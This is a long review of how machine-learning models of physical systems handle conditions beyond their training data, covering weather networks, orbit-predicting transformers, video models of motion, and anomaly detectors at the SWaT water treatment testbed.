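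Averaging can also produce errors that grow linearly. Let y be the temperature's departure from normal, made up of a predictable part m and an independent, unpredictable part e. The best average forecast is m. If both parts follow normal distributions, then on days with a given y the forecast is too cool by an average of

y · var(e) / (var(m) + var(e))

With standard deviations of 4.8 °C for m and 1.4 °C for e, the fraction is about 0.08. On days 15 °C above normal, the forecast would be 1.2 °C too cool on average, although it has no bias over the whole year. Each further degree of heat adds about 0.08 °C to the error, whereas a hard cap would add a full degree. Linear growth in the error is therefore not enough to show that a network has a cap, and its slope is more informative.

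*Turning Up the Heat* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that a lack of precedent explains all of the models' errors. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather forecast temperatures that were too low during summer heatwaves in the northern hemisphere, even when the heatwaves fell within the models' training years.

Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that together give the probability of each outcome. They tested operational versions of two probabilistic networks, GenCast and FGN, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on forecasts of heat in 2022. They also included a statistically corrected version of the ECMWF ensemble. The second column of the table covers all lead times, and the others cover forecasts three days ahead.

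| Ensemble | Heat records above every forecast in the ensemble | Observed records per predicted record | Improvement in record probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | 39–45% | 1.48 | – |
| ECMWF, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| GenCast | 11–21% | about 0.95 | 21% |
| FGN | 9–17% | 0.97 | 24% |

An ensemble could score well in the second column just by predicting extreme heat too often. The corrected ECMWF ensemble did predict too many records, as only 0.72 occurred for each one it predicted. The two networks missed few records without raising many false alarms.

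However, averaging probably does not explain all of HRES's advantage. Zhang and colleagues selected only events for which both HRES and the operational GraphCast had predicted a record. Selecting events by forecast removes much of an average forecast's disadvantage, yet HRES was still more accurate, though on far fewer events. Wessel and colleagues also found that HRES was warmer than the average of ECMWF's ensemble in more than 80% of the record cases, which they attribute to HRES being a single simulation. But a simulation drawn at random from a perfect ensemble would be cooler than the average about as often as warmer, even on record days. So HRES probably had some other advantage as well, or the ensemble was too cool.

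Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic networks to have similar trouble with record-breaking weather because these networks learn from the same historical data. Wessel and colleagues' results are good evidence against this for heat, but they cover only one year and do not include cold or wind.

### Training without the strongest cyclones

Predicting a local record is a limited test of extrapolation, because similar weather may have occurred elsewhere. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed strong storms from a network's training data to test it on storms stronger than any tropical examples it was trained on. A gray swan is an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

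Sun and colleagues used FourCastNet, an earlier weather network that takes little enough compute to train many times. Tropical cyclones range from Category 1 to Category 5, and stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centre. The researchers removed every global snapshot with a tropical sea-level pressure below 988 hPa, which excluded nearly all cyclones of Category 3 and above and a quarter of the training data. In other versions of the training set, they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean, or removed random snapshots that had no strong cyclones. They trained five copies of the network on each of the five training sets, starting each copy from different random weights.

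The test used 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018–2023, with central pressures below 970 hPa in ERA5.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Complete | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| Random quarter removed | About the same |
| No strong cyclones | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| No strong cyclones in the western Pacific | Many Pacific storms fall well below 970 hPa |
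| No strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | Many Atlantic storms fall well below 970 hPa |

The version trained without strong cyclones predicted a Category 3 storm when the real storm reached Category 5. When Sun and colleagues started it from a cyclone stronger than any in its training data, it predicted the storm would weaken. A few runs reached 970 hPa, but only because the forecast had become unstable.

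An ordinary evaluation would have missed this, because all versions had similar accuracy for global weather, weaker cyclones and cyclone tracks, which depend mostly on large-scale winds. Removing data at random had almost no effect, so the smaller amount of data was not the cause.

The training data still contained pressures below 988 hPa in mid-latitude winter storms, but these did not help with tropical cyclones. Temperature contrasts between air masses drive the winter storms, whereas heat from condensing water vapour drives tropical cyclones, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two. Pacific cyclones did help with Atlantic ones because the mechanism is the same.

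### Borrowing from other regions

In October 2026, the University of Chicago's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth announced in *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events* that AI models can predict unprecedented events by learning from other regions. Much of the evidence comes from a storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024, which Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*.

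In ERA5, average rainfall over a 100 km box around Dubai reached 60 mm in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 mm for the same area in the training data. Five days ahead, GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS network both predicted a peak above 50 mm. FuXi got the timing and location right but predicted less than 33 mm. Northward wind and humidity were each near the extreme of their local range but not unprecedented. Together, they carried more moisture north than they had in any event near Dubai in the training data.

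Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways a network could have predicted this. It could have learned from weaker storms near Dubai (extrapolation) or from equally strong or stronger storms of the same type elsewhere (translocation). They found many storms of the second kind between 20° and 50° north in the training data, and further training experiments pointed to translocation. They found no evidence of extrapolation.

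The evidence for translocation is weaker here than in the cyclone experiment. Retraining GraphCast or AIFS without similar storms from other regions would have tested it directly, but this was too expensive. Sun and colleagues showed that the networks' rainfall forecasts for Dubai use information from a wide area, but they acknowledge that this does not prove the networks learned from distant storms.

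The Dubai forecast also concerns rainfall as ERA5 represents it. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* that Dubai Airport measured 144 mm in 24 hours and that the highest reading in the country was 259.5 mm. An accurate forecast of the average over a 100 km box would have warned of a dangerous storm but not shown how much rain would fall at any one place.

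The two results are compatible because the Dubai storm was unprecedented locally but not globally, while the cyclone experiment removed strong tropical cyclones in every ocean from the training data. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) makes the same distinction about the label "record-breaking". The distinction matters for dam and harbour design, because an engineer may need to know about a storm stronger than any in the global record.

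Many of Zhang and colleagues' records were also records only for their location, so translocation makes the networks' poor results on them harder to explain. Averaging probably accounts for some of the underprediction. Translocation may also work less well for heat, which depends on local conditions such as how dry the soil is. Translocation was incomplete even for cyclones, since the versions missing one ocean performed worse than the version with complete data.

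Physics-based simulations could supply extremes that no region has recorded. Both Zhang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues suggest adding simulated extremes to the training data, but fitting an artificial cyclone into a realistic global state is difficult. Data-driven and physics-based models can also be combined. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* describes a study of the North China floods of July 2023, in which Pangu-Weather supplied the conditions at the edges of a regional physics-based model. This combination gave useful forecasts of 400 mm rainfall up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with three days when a physics-based global model supplied those conditions.

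### When wind and pressure disagree

A forecast that underpredicts an extreme may still be physically possible. To find impossible forecasts, researchers check whether the forecast variables are physically consistent with each other.

Sun and colleagues checked the balance of forces in FourCastNet's cyclones. Above the layer of air slowed by friction with the surface, the wind circling a cyclone approximately satisfies

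g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f·V

V is the wind speed, r is the distance from the centre and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Z is the height at which the pressure has a given value, here 500 hPa, and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation at that latitude. The left side is the inward push from the pressure difference, and the right side is the inward push required to keep the air on its curved path.

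Suppose the wind is 50 m/s at 50 km from the centre, and f is 0.00005 per second. The right side is then 0.0525 m/s², so the 500 hPa surface must rise by about 5.4 m for each kilometre away from the centre. If a forecast had the same wind but only half that slope, its pressure field could balance a wind of only 35 m/s.

ERA5's cyclones satisfy the equation closely because a physical model helped to produce them, but FourCastNet's cyclones did not satisfy it within about 200 km of the centre. The strongest wind implied by the pressure field was too far from the centre, and the mismatch was largest when the forecast began with a strong cyclone.

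The version trained on all cyclones predicted the strength of strong cyclones much more accurately than the version trained without them, but its cyclones satisfied the balance equation hardly any better. Sun and colleagues conclude that the second version failed to extrapolate mainly because its training data lacked strong cyclones, not because its predictions lacked balance. A network forced to obey the equation might therefore still underpredict the strength of an unprecedented cyclone.

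Averaging may contribute to the imbalance. If a cyclone could be in either of two places 200 km apart, the average of the two outcomes is a broad, shallow storm that the atmosphere may be unable to produce. Even if the centre is fixed, the average of several balanced storms need not be balanced, because the balance equation contains the square of the wind speed, V².

Newer networks seem to do better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated GenCast, FGN and FourCastNet 3 on 178 tropical cyclones. The operational networks among them reproduced the relation between wind and pressure in ECMWF's higher-resolution analyses, after adjustment for differences in the separate distributions of wind and pressure. This is a weaker test than checking whether the forces balance at each distance from the centre, so it does not show that their cyclones are in balance. Their storm intensities stayed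 close to those in ERA5, which underestimates the intensity of strong cyclones.

### Small-scale energy and the growth of errors

Averaging also blurs fronts and gusts. Meteorologists can measure the blurring by splitting the wind field into waves of different lengths and calculating the kinetic energy in each. A blurred forecast has too little energy at short wavelengths. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists failure to reproduce small-scale statistics among the known faults of AI weather models. Zhang and colleagues note that probabilistic networks are meant to avoid the smoothing by predicting the whole range of outcomes.

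Another test is to run a model many times from almost identical starting conditions and measure how quickly the forecasts diverge. In the atmosphere, tiny errors grow fastest at small scales and then spread to larger ones. This is the butterfly effect, and it limits how far better measurements can extend a forecast. Suppose the first tenfold reduction in the starting error extends a useful forecast by four days, and each further tenfold reduction adds half as much time as the one before. The total gain then stays below eight days, however small the starting error becomes.

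Selz and Craig found that small errors in AI weather models grow at the same rate as larger ones, rather than faster, as they do in the real atmosphere. Each tenfold reduction in the initial error would therefore add the same number of days to the forecast. If the atmosphere behaved this way, better measurements could extend weather forecasts without limit.

A later study by Selz and Craig found the same fault in newer networks, both deterministic ones and generative ones that produce a range of possible forecasts. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found no butterfly effect in networks trained on ERA5 or on data from a simplified climate model, including a generative network similar to GenCast.

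The one exception in their tests was the version of Pangu-Weather that forecasts in one-hour steps. Pangu-Weather has separate networks for steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours, and forecasters normally combine them, using the longest steps possible. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each network alone. With 24-hour steps, forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days, but small errors grew too slowly. With one-hour steps, small errors grew rapidly, much as in a physics-based model, but forecasts stayed useful for only two days.

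The one-hour network was not physically correct either. The variance of the difference between two unrelated weather states is twice the variance of either one, so the spread between forecasts should level off at that value. At the smallest scales, the spread between the network's forecasts exceeded this limit.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing butterfly effect to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They tested this on a simple mathematical system with eight slow variables coupled to 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, predicted them well but lacked the butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables at the shortest interval had rapid error growth, but their forecast errors were about seven times larger. All the networks minimized squared error, which favors predicting an average, so this averaging was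 probably not the main cause.

The same omission lets a network "forecast" the past. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained one on ERA5 with the inputs and outputs reversed, and its reconstructions of earlier weather were useful for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the forward version's forecasts. A physics-based model run backwards breaks down quickly, because friction and mixing destroy small-scale differences and reversing these processes makes tiny errors grow rapidly. Hassanzadeh and colleagues describe the network's success as an apparent violation of the second law of thermodynamics. However, a network can infer a typical past from the large-scale pattern without reversing the physical processes that led to it.

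How much these faults matter depends on what the model is used for. When starting errors are of ordinary size, spread grows at similar rates in AI and physics-based models, so a ten-day forecast may lose little accuracy. The missing butterfly effect may even improve the forecast, since the network learns the typical influence of small motions without their rapidly growing errors. But such a network would give a misleading estimate of how far ahead the weather can be predicted.

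### Realistic responses to invented disturbances

Some experiments suggest that weather networks have learned much about how the atmosphere moves. Sun and colleagues cite tests by Hakim and Masanam in which networks predicted the atmosphere's response to localised disturbances unlike any pattern in the training data. These disturbances were not extreme. The result is therefore consistent with the failure on unseen cyclones, because a network can learn how a disturbance spreads and still underpredict a storm stronger than those in its training data.

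In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) looked for small changes to starting conditions that would turn an ordinary cyclone into an extreme one. They used a weather model that lets software calculate how each starting value affects the forecast, and adjusted the starting conditions for Hurricane Fiona (2022), which had moved north over the Atlantic. In the altered forecast, the storm turned west towards the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. They found similar outcomes for four other Atlantic hurricanes.

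The altered Fiona kept the warm core of a tropical storm, so it was plausible in at least that respect. But a search for the most extreme outcome may also find starting conditions that produce it only because of an error in the model. Running a physics-based model from the same altered conditions would help to tell a possible hurricane from one caused by such an error.

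## Simulated motion: accurate trajectories from the wrong law

Researchers choose the law that determines how a simulated planet or pendulum moves, so they can check whether that law allows a network's prediction. They cannot be certain that the real atmosphere would allow an extreme hurricane in a weather network's forecast. Experiments with simulated motion show that a network can predict it very accurately without relying on the law used in the simulation, although researchers disagree about how to tell when this has happened.

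### Two laws that fit the same orbit

Suppose every training record shows a planet on a circular orbit at the Earth's distance from a star like the Sun. The planet accelerates towards the star at 0.0059 m/s². Under Newton's law of gravitation, the acceleration is

a = GM/r²

where G is a constant, M is the star's mass and r is the distance. A law under which the acceleration is 0.0059 m/s² at every distance fits these records equally well, so the data leave the law underspecified. At twice the distance, Newton's law gives 0.0015 m/s², while the constant law still gives 0.0059 m/s², four times as much. The period of a circular orbit is 2π√(r/a), so the constant law predicts a year lasting 1.4 Earth years there instead of 2.8.

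Records from several distances would rule out the constant law, but a network that receives a planet's earlier positions can predict its motion without calculating the force. Johannes Kepler found in the 17th century that planets follow ellipses with the Sun at one focus, and Isaac Newton later explained these ellipses by a force. The network can fit an ellipse to the earlier positions and continue the curve. Its predictions will match Newton's as long as nothing disturbs the planet. If a passing star changed the planet's velocity, the old ellipse would no longer apply, but the law of force would still give the right motion from the new velocity.

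### A network trained on ten million solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned Newtonian mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets that did not attract each other. The stars had 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass, and the average sizes of the orbits ranged from 0.3 to 42 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the Earth's distance from the Sun.

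Each training sequence listed 1,000 positions at intervals of a week or six months. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins about 2 million km wide. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next bin, much as a language model predicts the next word.

On solar systems absent from the training data, the network explained more than 99.99% of the variance in position. Planets move so little between observations that even assuming no movement would explain about 99.8% of the variance around each orbit's average position, judging by the errors that Vafa and colleagues report. The network's squared error was still about 6,000 times smaller than that of this rule when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead.

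### From predicted forces to a formula

To find out which law the network relied on, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further) to predict the force on the planet at each point of its orbit. They first used the eight planets of our solar system and supplied the true force at 1% of the points. The network's predictions for the other points were poor.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in 9,000 other systems, each with one planet, and tested it on 1,000 more. To turn the predictions into a formula, they used symbolic regression, a computer search through combinations of operations such as addition, multiplication, sines and exponentials for a short formula that fits well. The correct answer was m₁m₂/r² times a constant, where m₁ is the planet's mass and m₂ the star's. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of predictions:

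| Sample | Fitted formula, up to a constant | Conflict with Newton's law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) | A heavier star pulls less |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) | Distance has no effect |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | Distance has no effect |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | The strength is negative at some distances |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) | Distance has no effect |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The evidence for five separate laws is weak, because all five samples came from one fine-tuned network. The search always returns some formula, so if the predictions are erratic, different samples of them can easily produce different formulas. The results do show that the predicted forces did not follow Newton's law.

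As a control, Vafa and colleagues repeated the procedure with an "oracle", a simple model given the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted each force from the two most similar labelled examples, and the search then recovered Newton's law from all five samples. The method can therefore find the law when the predictions are good enough.

But the oracle had an advantage, because it received the planet's mass and the network did not. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so the network could hardly infer it from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by including two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. The masses stay the same within a system, so the network only had to learn how the force changes with distance.

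They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, which visibly move each other. This time the search returned m₁/exp(r). Under this formula, the force does weaken with distance, but doubling the distance from 1 to 2 AU divides it by 2.7 instead of 4, and doubling it from 10 to 20 AU divides it by about 22,000.

### The inductive-bias probe

A network could fail to learn forces yet still use the right masses, positions and velocities for other tasks. Vafa and colleagues therefore designed a more general test, the inductive-bias probe. An inductive bias is a learning method's tendency to prefer some functions over others when the data allow many. If a network has learned Newtonian mechanics, they argue, it should generalize from a few examples in ways that depend on the state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The probe has five steps:

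1. Choose a random linear function of the state and calculate its value for 100 examples from different solar systems.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network to predict these values from the sequences of positions.
3. Repeat with new functions and examples until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
4. Run every copy on the same new sequences and measure how much its predictions differ between each pair of sequences.
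5. Do the same with an oracle that receives the state directly, and compare the results.

For two sequences x and x′, the measure of similarity is

I(x, x′) = −(1/100) Σ (mₖ(x) − mₖ(x′))²

where mₖ is the k-th fine-tuned copy. The closer I is to zero, the more alike the predictions are. Vafa and colleagues group the pairs by the oracle's value of I and calculate the network's average for each group. If the network generalizes as the oracle does, the two values are equal and the points lie on a 45-degree line.

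If two planets have almost the same position, velocity and masses, any smooth function of the state has almost the same value for both. If the fine-tuned copies often predict 3 for one planet and 8 for the other, they are relying on something else. The orbit network failed in this way, and it also made similar predictions for planets in very different states. The network trained on pairs of bodies also did poorly, even in an easier version of the probe where the new inputs came from partly labelled sequences.

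### Reading the network without retraining it

The main objection to these tests is that fine-tuning changes the network. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment without changing the network's weights. They fitted only a linear formula that calculates the force from the network's activations, the numbers its layers produce. On 50 sets of orbits outside the training conditions, the calculated forces had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05.

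The linear formula was also fitted to examples of true forces, so the fitting alone might have recovered the force. Internò and colleagues checked this by fitting a linear formula directly to the network's inputs, which gave a correlation of 0.45. Much of the information therefore came from the network's own processing. They also found that fine-tuning weakened the link between the activations and the planet's speed and distance, but not the link to its mass.

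They attribute this loss to fine-tuning data in which every star had the Sun's mass. That explanation fits the test on our own solar system better than the test on thousands of other solar systems, for which Vafa and colleagues say they used stars of many masses.

Symbolic regression on the unchanged network's readout also failed to recover Newton's law exactly. It gave 1/r² plus a leftover expression containing r and m₂, whereas in the correct law the masses multiply 1/r². This is stronger evidence that the activations contain information about the force than that the network uses the law to predict orbits.

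Vafa and colleagues had anticipated this problem, noting that a readout can find several kinds of information in a network without showing which kind the network uses. Their probe instead measures how the network behaves when adapted to a new task. Both results can be right, since the activations could contain information about the force that has little influence on what the network learns from a small new dataset.

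Fine-tuning can also make a poor network look good. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had failed to predict a simulated supernova well. Estimates of the gas's internal energy read out from the unchanged networks correlated with the true values at only about 0.2. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, apparently because the network learned the answer during the test.

### How context length changes what the network learns

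Changing the training can bring a transformer closer to Newton's law. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the 7,000 bins. The original network had to learn from the data which bins were neighbours. A linear readout of its representation of the bins explained only 86% of the variance in their true positions. Poor representations of position make it hard to calculate distances, and therefore forces.

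With ordinary numerical coordinates in place of the bins, small prediction errors built up until simulated planets often fell into the star or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to correct such errors. With the best noise level, it predicted orbits more accurately than networks that used bins.

The last change was to limit how many past positions the network received. For a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives approximately

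next position = 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends its path towards the star. A network given 100 positions can fit the whole ellipse, but one given only two cannot, so it has to learn how the acceleration depends on position.

Liu and colleagues tested for both methods with linear readouts:

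| Positions the network receives | Variance in force explained | Variance in the ellipse's dimensions explained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

The network with the longer record predicted orbits more accurately, probably because fitting a curve to many points reduces the effect of noise. A modeller comparing the two by held-out error would therefore choose the one that fits ellipses.

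The experiment was simpler than Vafa and colleagues' because every planet orbited the same star, so the acceleration depended only on position. In their data the stars had different masses, and a network would need at least three positions to infer the mass from how strongly the path bends.

Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned the force will predict unfamiliar situations better. One could test this by running both networks at distances beyond the training range, or after a sudden change in a planet's velocity.

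Building more physics into the network also helps. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) contrasts the transformer's failure with a graph network from which researchers could recover the law of gravitation. The graph network represents each body and the force between each pair of bodies. Vafa and colleagues note that it had Newton's laws of motion built in, so it had to learn only the formula for the force.

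### Video models that copy the nearest example

Networks that generate video have a harder task because they must infer positions and speeds from pixels. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained such networks on videos of simulated balls that moved at constant speed, collided or fell under gravity. The networks received the first three frames, enough to show each ball's speed, and generated the rest.

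For a ball moving at constant speed, a network with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million videos, had an average speed error of 0.012 within the training range, close to the measurement error of 0.010. When the ball's size or speed was outside that range, the error was 0.427. More data did not reliably help. A medium-sized network's error outside the range was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

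Kang and colleagues then trained a network on balls moving at 1.0–1.25 or 3.75–4.0 units and showed it a ball moving at a speed in the gap between these ranges. In the generated video, the ball sped up or slowed down towards one of the training ranges, although no force acted on it. Training on some of the speeds in the gap improved the predictions, even without increasing the total number of videos.

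In another test, Kang and colleagues trained a network on videos of fast balls moving in both directions and then tested it on slow ones. In its predictions, some of the slow balls reversed direction in empty space. They suggest that the network was copying the closest training video. But a slow ball moving right is closer in velocity to a fast ball moving right than to one moving left, so the match would have to be based on something other than velocity, such as how the frames look.

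The evidence for copying is stronger in tests where two features matched different training examples. In all 1,400 tests, a network trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a blue square, or a red square into a red ball. Similar comparisons suggested that the networks matched examples by colour first, then size, then speed, then shape.

The networks did better at combining familiar objects in new ways. Kang and colleagues built scenes from eight types of object, four at a time, and asked people to judge whether the generated motion was physically plausible. When they trained on 60 combinations instead of 6, the share of videos of unseen combinations judged implausible fell from 67% to 10%. The total number of training videos also increased tenfold, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

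### A pendulum law learned from video

In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion. They took six video networks trained by other developers and adapted them to 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. They added no physical law to the training objective.

For small swings, the force pulling a pendulum back is almost proportional to its angle θ, and the period barely depends on the size of the swing. The exact force is proportional to sin θ, which is only 0.5% smaller than θ at 10° but 17% smaller at 60°. A real pendulum therefore takes 7.1% longer to complete a swing that reaches 60° than one that reaches 10°. As with the two laws of gravity, the approximation and the correct law are hard to tell apart from records of small swings. Only 1% of the training clips contained swings beyond 45°.

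Li, Wang and colleagues showed each network a two-second clip of a swinging pendulum and had it continue the motion without any shaking. Five of the six networks reproduced the longer period of large swings. The effect remained when the clip showed a pendulum with a constant period, so the networks had not simply copied the period from the clip. In a separate test, the researchers weakened, replaced or stopped the shaking halfway through a video. The most accurate network, Wan, followed the change correctly in 60 of 63 cases.

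The networks also did not always copy the nearest training example. The training lamps had effective lengths of 0.81 to 1.51 m. When Li, Wang and colleagues tested lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 m, Wan and two other networks always generated swings that corresponded to lengths outside that range.

Earlier training on other videos seems to matter. Two networks whose video-generating parts had no such training had about half of Wan's error on validation videos. But when the pendulum's length was beyond the training range, their generated swings matched that length in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, while Wan's matched in all 36. They also merged three hanging objects into one. Kang and colleagues also trained their video-generating networks from scratch, which may explain part of the disagreement. The pendulum test was also easier in one respect, because the new lengths were only 14–17% beyond the nearest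 training length.

Even the adapted networks sometimes produced impossible motion. When Li, Wang and colleagues supplied a single frame of a lamp held at 60°, Hunyuan, the network with the second-lowest trajectory error, left it motionless in the air. Given two seconds of real swinging, the same network continued the motion correctly. It had learned how a moving pendulum behaves but could not start one from rest at an unfamiliar angle. In other tests from a single frame, three networks generated swings that mostly grew without any shaking, which would require energy that nothing supplied. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that current video generators do not enforce physical laws as hard constraints, so a network that passes one test can still break the same law in another.

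Brief events were harder to learn. Li, Wang and colleagues also trained Wan on a block rocking on a shaking floor. A real block loses speed each time it hits the floor, but in the generated videos the loss was only 31% of the correct amount. Replacing the network's own earlier frames with correct ones reduced the error in the block's motion by about a fifth, but the loss of speed at each impact was still less than half the correct amount.

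## Attack detectors at a water treatment plant

A model that predicts what a physical system will do next can also serve as an alarm. If a plant's readings depart sharply from the prediction, a device may have failed, or an attacker may have falsified sensor data or taken over a pump. A detector that relies on relations that held only under the conditions in its training data can raise alarms when nothing is wrong and miss readings that are physically impossible.

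### An alarm based on prediction error

Feng, Palleti and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection*, describe the most common design. At each time step t, a fitted function f predicts the sensor readings x from earlier readings and from earlier states u of the actuators, which are the pumps, valves and other devices that act on the plant:

x̂(t) = f(x(t−p), …, x(t−1), u(t−p), …, u(t−1))

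The detector raises an alarm if the distance between the predicted and actual readings exceeds a threshold τ:

‖x̂(t) − x(t)‖ > τ

Modellers usually fit f only to data from normal operation, because records of attacks are rare and the next attack may look different. An autoencoder, a related type of network, compresses the current readings into a few numbers and reconstructs the readings from them. It reconstructs unfamiliar combinations of readings less accurately than familiar ones, so the reconstruction error can replace the prediction error for detecting attacks.

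Because of sensor noise, no threshold perfectly separates normal readings from attacks. In their study of industrial control systems (ICS), *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) set the threshold for their neural networks so that 99.95% of normal validation readings stayed below it. With one reading per second, this allows about 43 seconds of false alarms a day, as long as normal operation stays the same.

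Combining all the errors into one number can hide a fault in a single device. Suppose a detector averages the squared errors of 51 readings, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. If one sensor is wrong by three standard deviations, the average rises by 9/51, or about 0.18. Errors of 0.42 standard deviations in every reading would have the same effect.

### The SWaT testbed

Much of the research uses records from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working plant that the Singapore University of Technology and Design built for security research. It produces about five gallons of treated water per minute in six stages:

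1. A tank takes in and stores raw water.
2. Sensors measure the water's conductivity, acidity and oxidation potential, and pumps add chemicals if necessary.
3. Fine membranes filter the water.
4. Ultraviolet lamps destroy the remaining chlorine.
5. Reverse osmosis removes inorganic impurities.
6. A tank stores the clean water.

Six controllers run the plant using 24 sensors and 27 actuators. In 2015, researchers started it from empty and recorded all 51 values every second for 11 days. The plant ran normally for the first seven days, and over the last four the researchers attacked it repeatedly by falsifying readings or taking over actuators, sometimes in several stages of the plant at once. Some of the false values were far outside the normal range, but others were well within it, so upper and lower limits would not catch every attack.

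Researchers count the attacks differently. Feng and colleagues count 36, Fung and colleagues use 32, and *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) gives 41. *CANDI* (2026), a study of detectors under distribution shift, lists 449,919 readings in the test set and classifies 12.1% of them, or about 15 hours of readings, as attacks.

### When normal operation changes

Harmless changes between the two recordings can raise alarms. *DAICS* (2020) gives the example of a conductivity sensor in the second stage, whose readings ranged from 251 to 272 microsiemens per centimetre in the training set and from 168 to 267 in the test set. Scaling the training range to run from 0 to 1 turns a reading of 168 into about −4. A network trained only on values between 0 and 1 from this sensor may then make large errors on other readings too, because it uses the conductivity to predict them.

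The detector also flags the first use of a backup pump as an anomaly if the pump never ran during training, even though the plant is designed to switch to it. *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks* (2019) reports a false alarm of about three and a half minutes that involved two pumps in the dosing stage, while no stage was under attack.

*Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) compares each SWaT sensor's readings in the two recordings using cumulative curves, which give the share of readings below each value. The standard Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two such curves, but this exaggerates small shifts. If a sensor reads 7.00–7.01 in one recording and 7.02–7.03 in the other, the largest gap is 1, the highest possible value. The study therefore uses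 the area between the curves, which is only 0.02 in this example. Even by this measure, many sensors differed greatly between the recordings, although the water level in the first tank had nearly the same distribution in both. The attacks probably caused some of the differences.

*CANDI* applied another test, which checks whether a series tends to return to a stable level. The test found no evidence that SWaT does (p = 0.83).

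Feng and colleagues' results suggest how many extra alarms such changes can cause. They trained an LSTM on the first five days of data and used the next two to set a threshold that at most 0.1% of normal readings would exceed. During the four days of attacks, the LSTM raised an alarm on 0.57% of the normal readings, or about eight minutes a day, compared with one and a half minutes at 0.1%. Not all of these alarms came from drift, because a plant can take time to recover after an attack ends.

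Some researchers deal with drift by leaving out the sensors that changed, but the detector then no longer monitors those sensors. *DAICS* instead updates the model with a small amount of new data when the plant's equipment or settings change. *CANDI* also adapts the detector while it is in use. Any detector that keeps learning from live data needs some protection against learning from an attack, because it would then classify the attack as normal.

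### Impossible readings that raise no alarm

Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, tested whether detectors notice readings that the process could not produce. They distinguish three kinds of consistency:

- Spatial consistency means that readings taken at the same moment fit together. If a pump is running, for example, the flow meter behind it should show a flow.
- Temporal consistency means that each reading follows plausibly from the ones before it, so a tank level cannot jump by a metre in a second.
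- Statistical consistency means that a reading keeps its usual average, spread and noise.

The researchers took recordings of attacks and replaced the readings during each attack with artificial ones. In the simplest version, each affected reading stayed at its average value. A person watching the screen would soon notice that the levels and flows in a working plant had stopped changing. The table gives the recall, the share of readings during attacks that a detector flags.

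| Detector | Information it uses | Test data | Original recall | Recall with frozen readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASAD | One sensor's history | SWaT | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Mined rules | All sensors and actuators | Simulated water network | 0.47 | Below 0.001 |
| Autoregressive model | One sensor's last 20 readings | Simulated water network | 0.28 | 0 |
| Support vector machine | Three sensors at two times | SWaT simulator | 1.00 | 1.00 |

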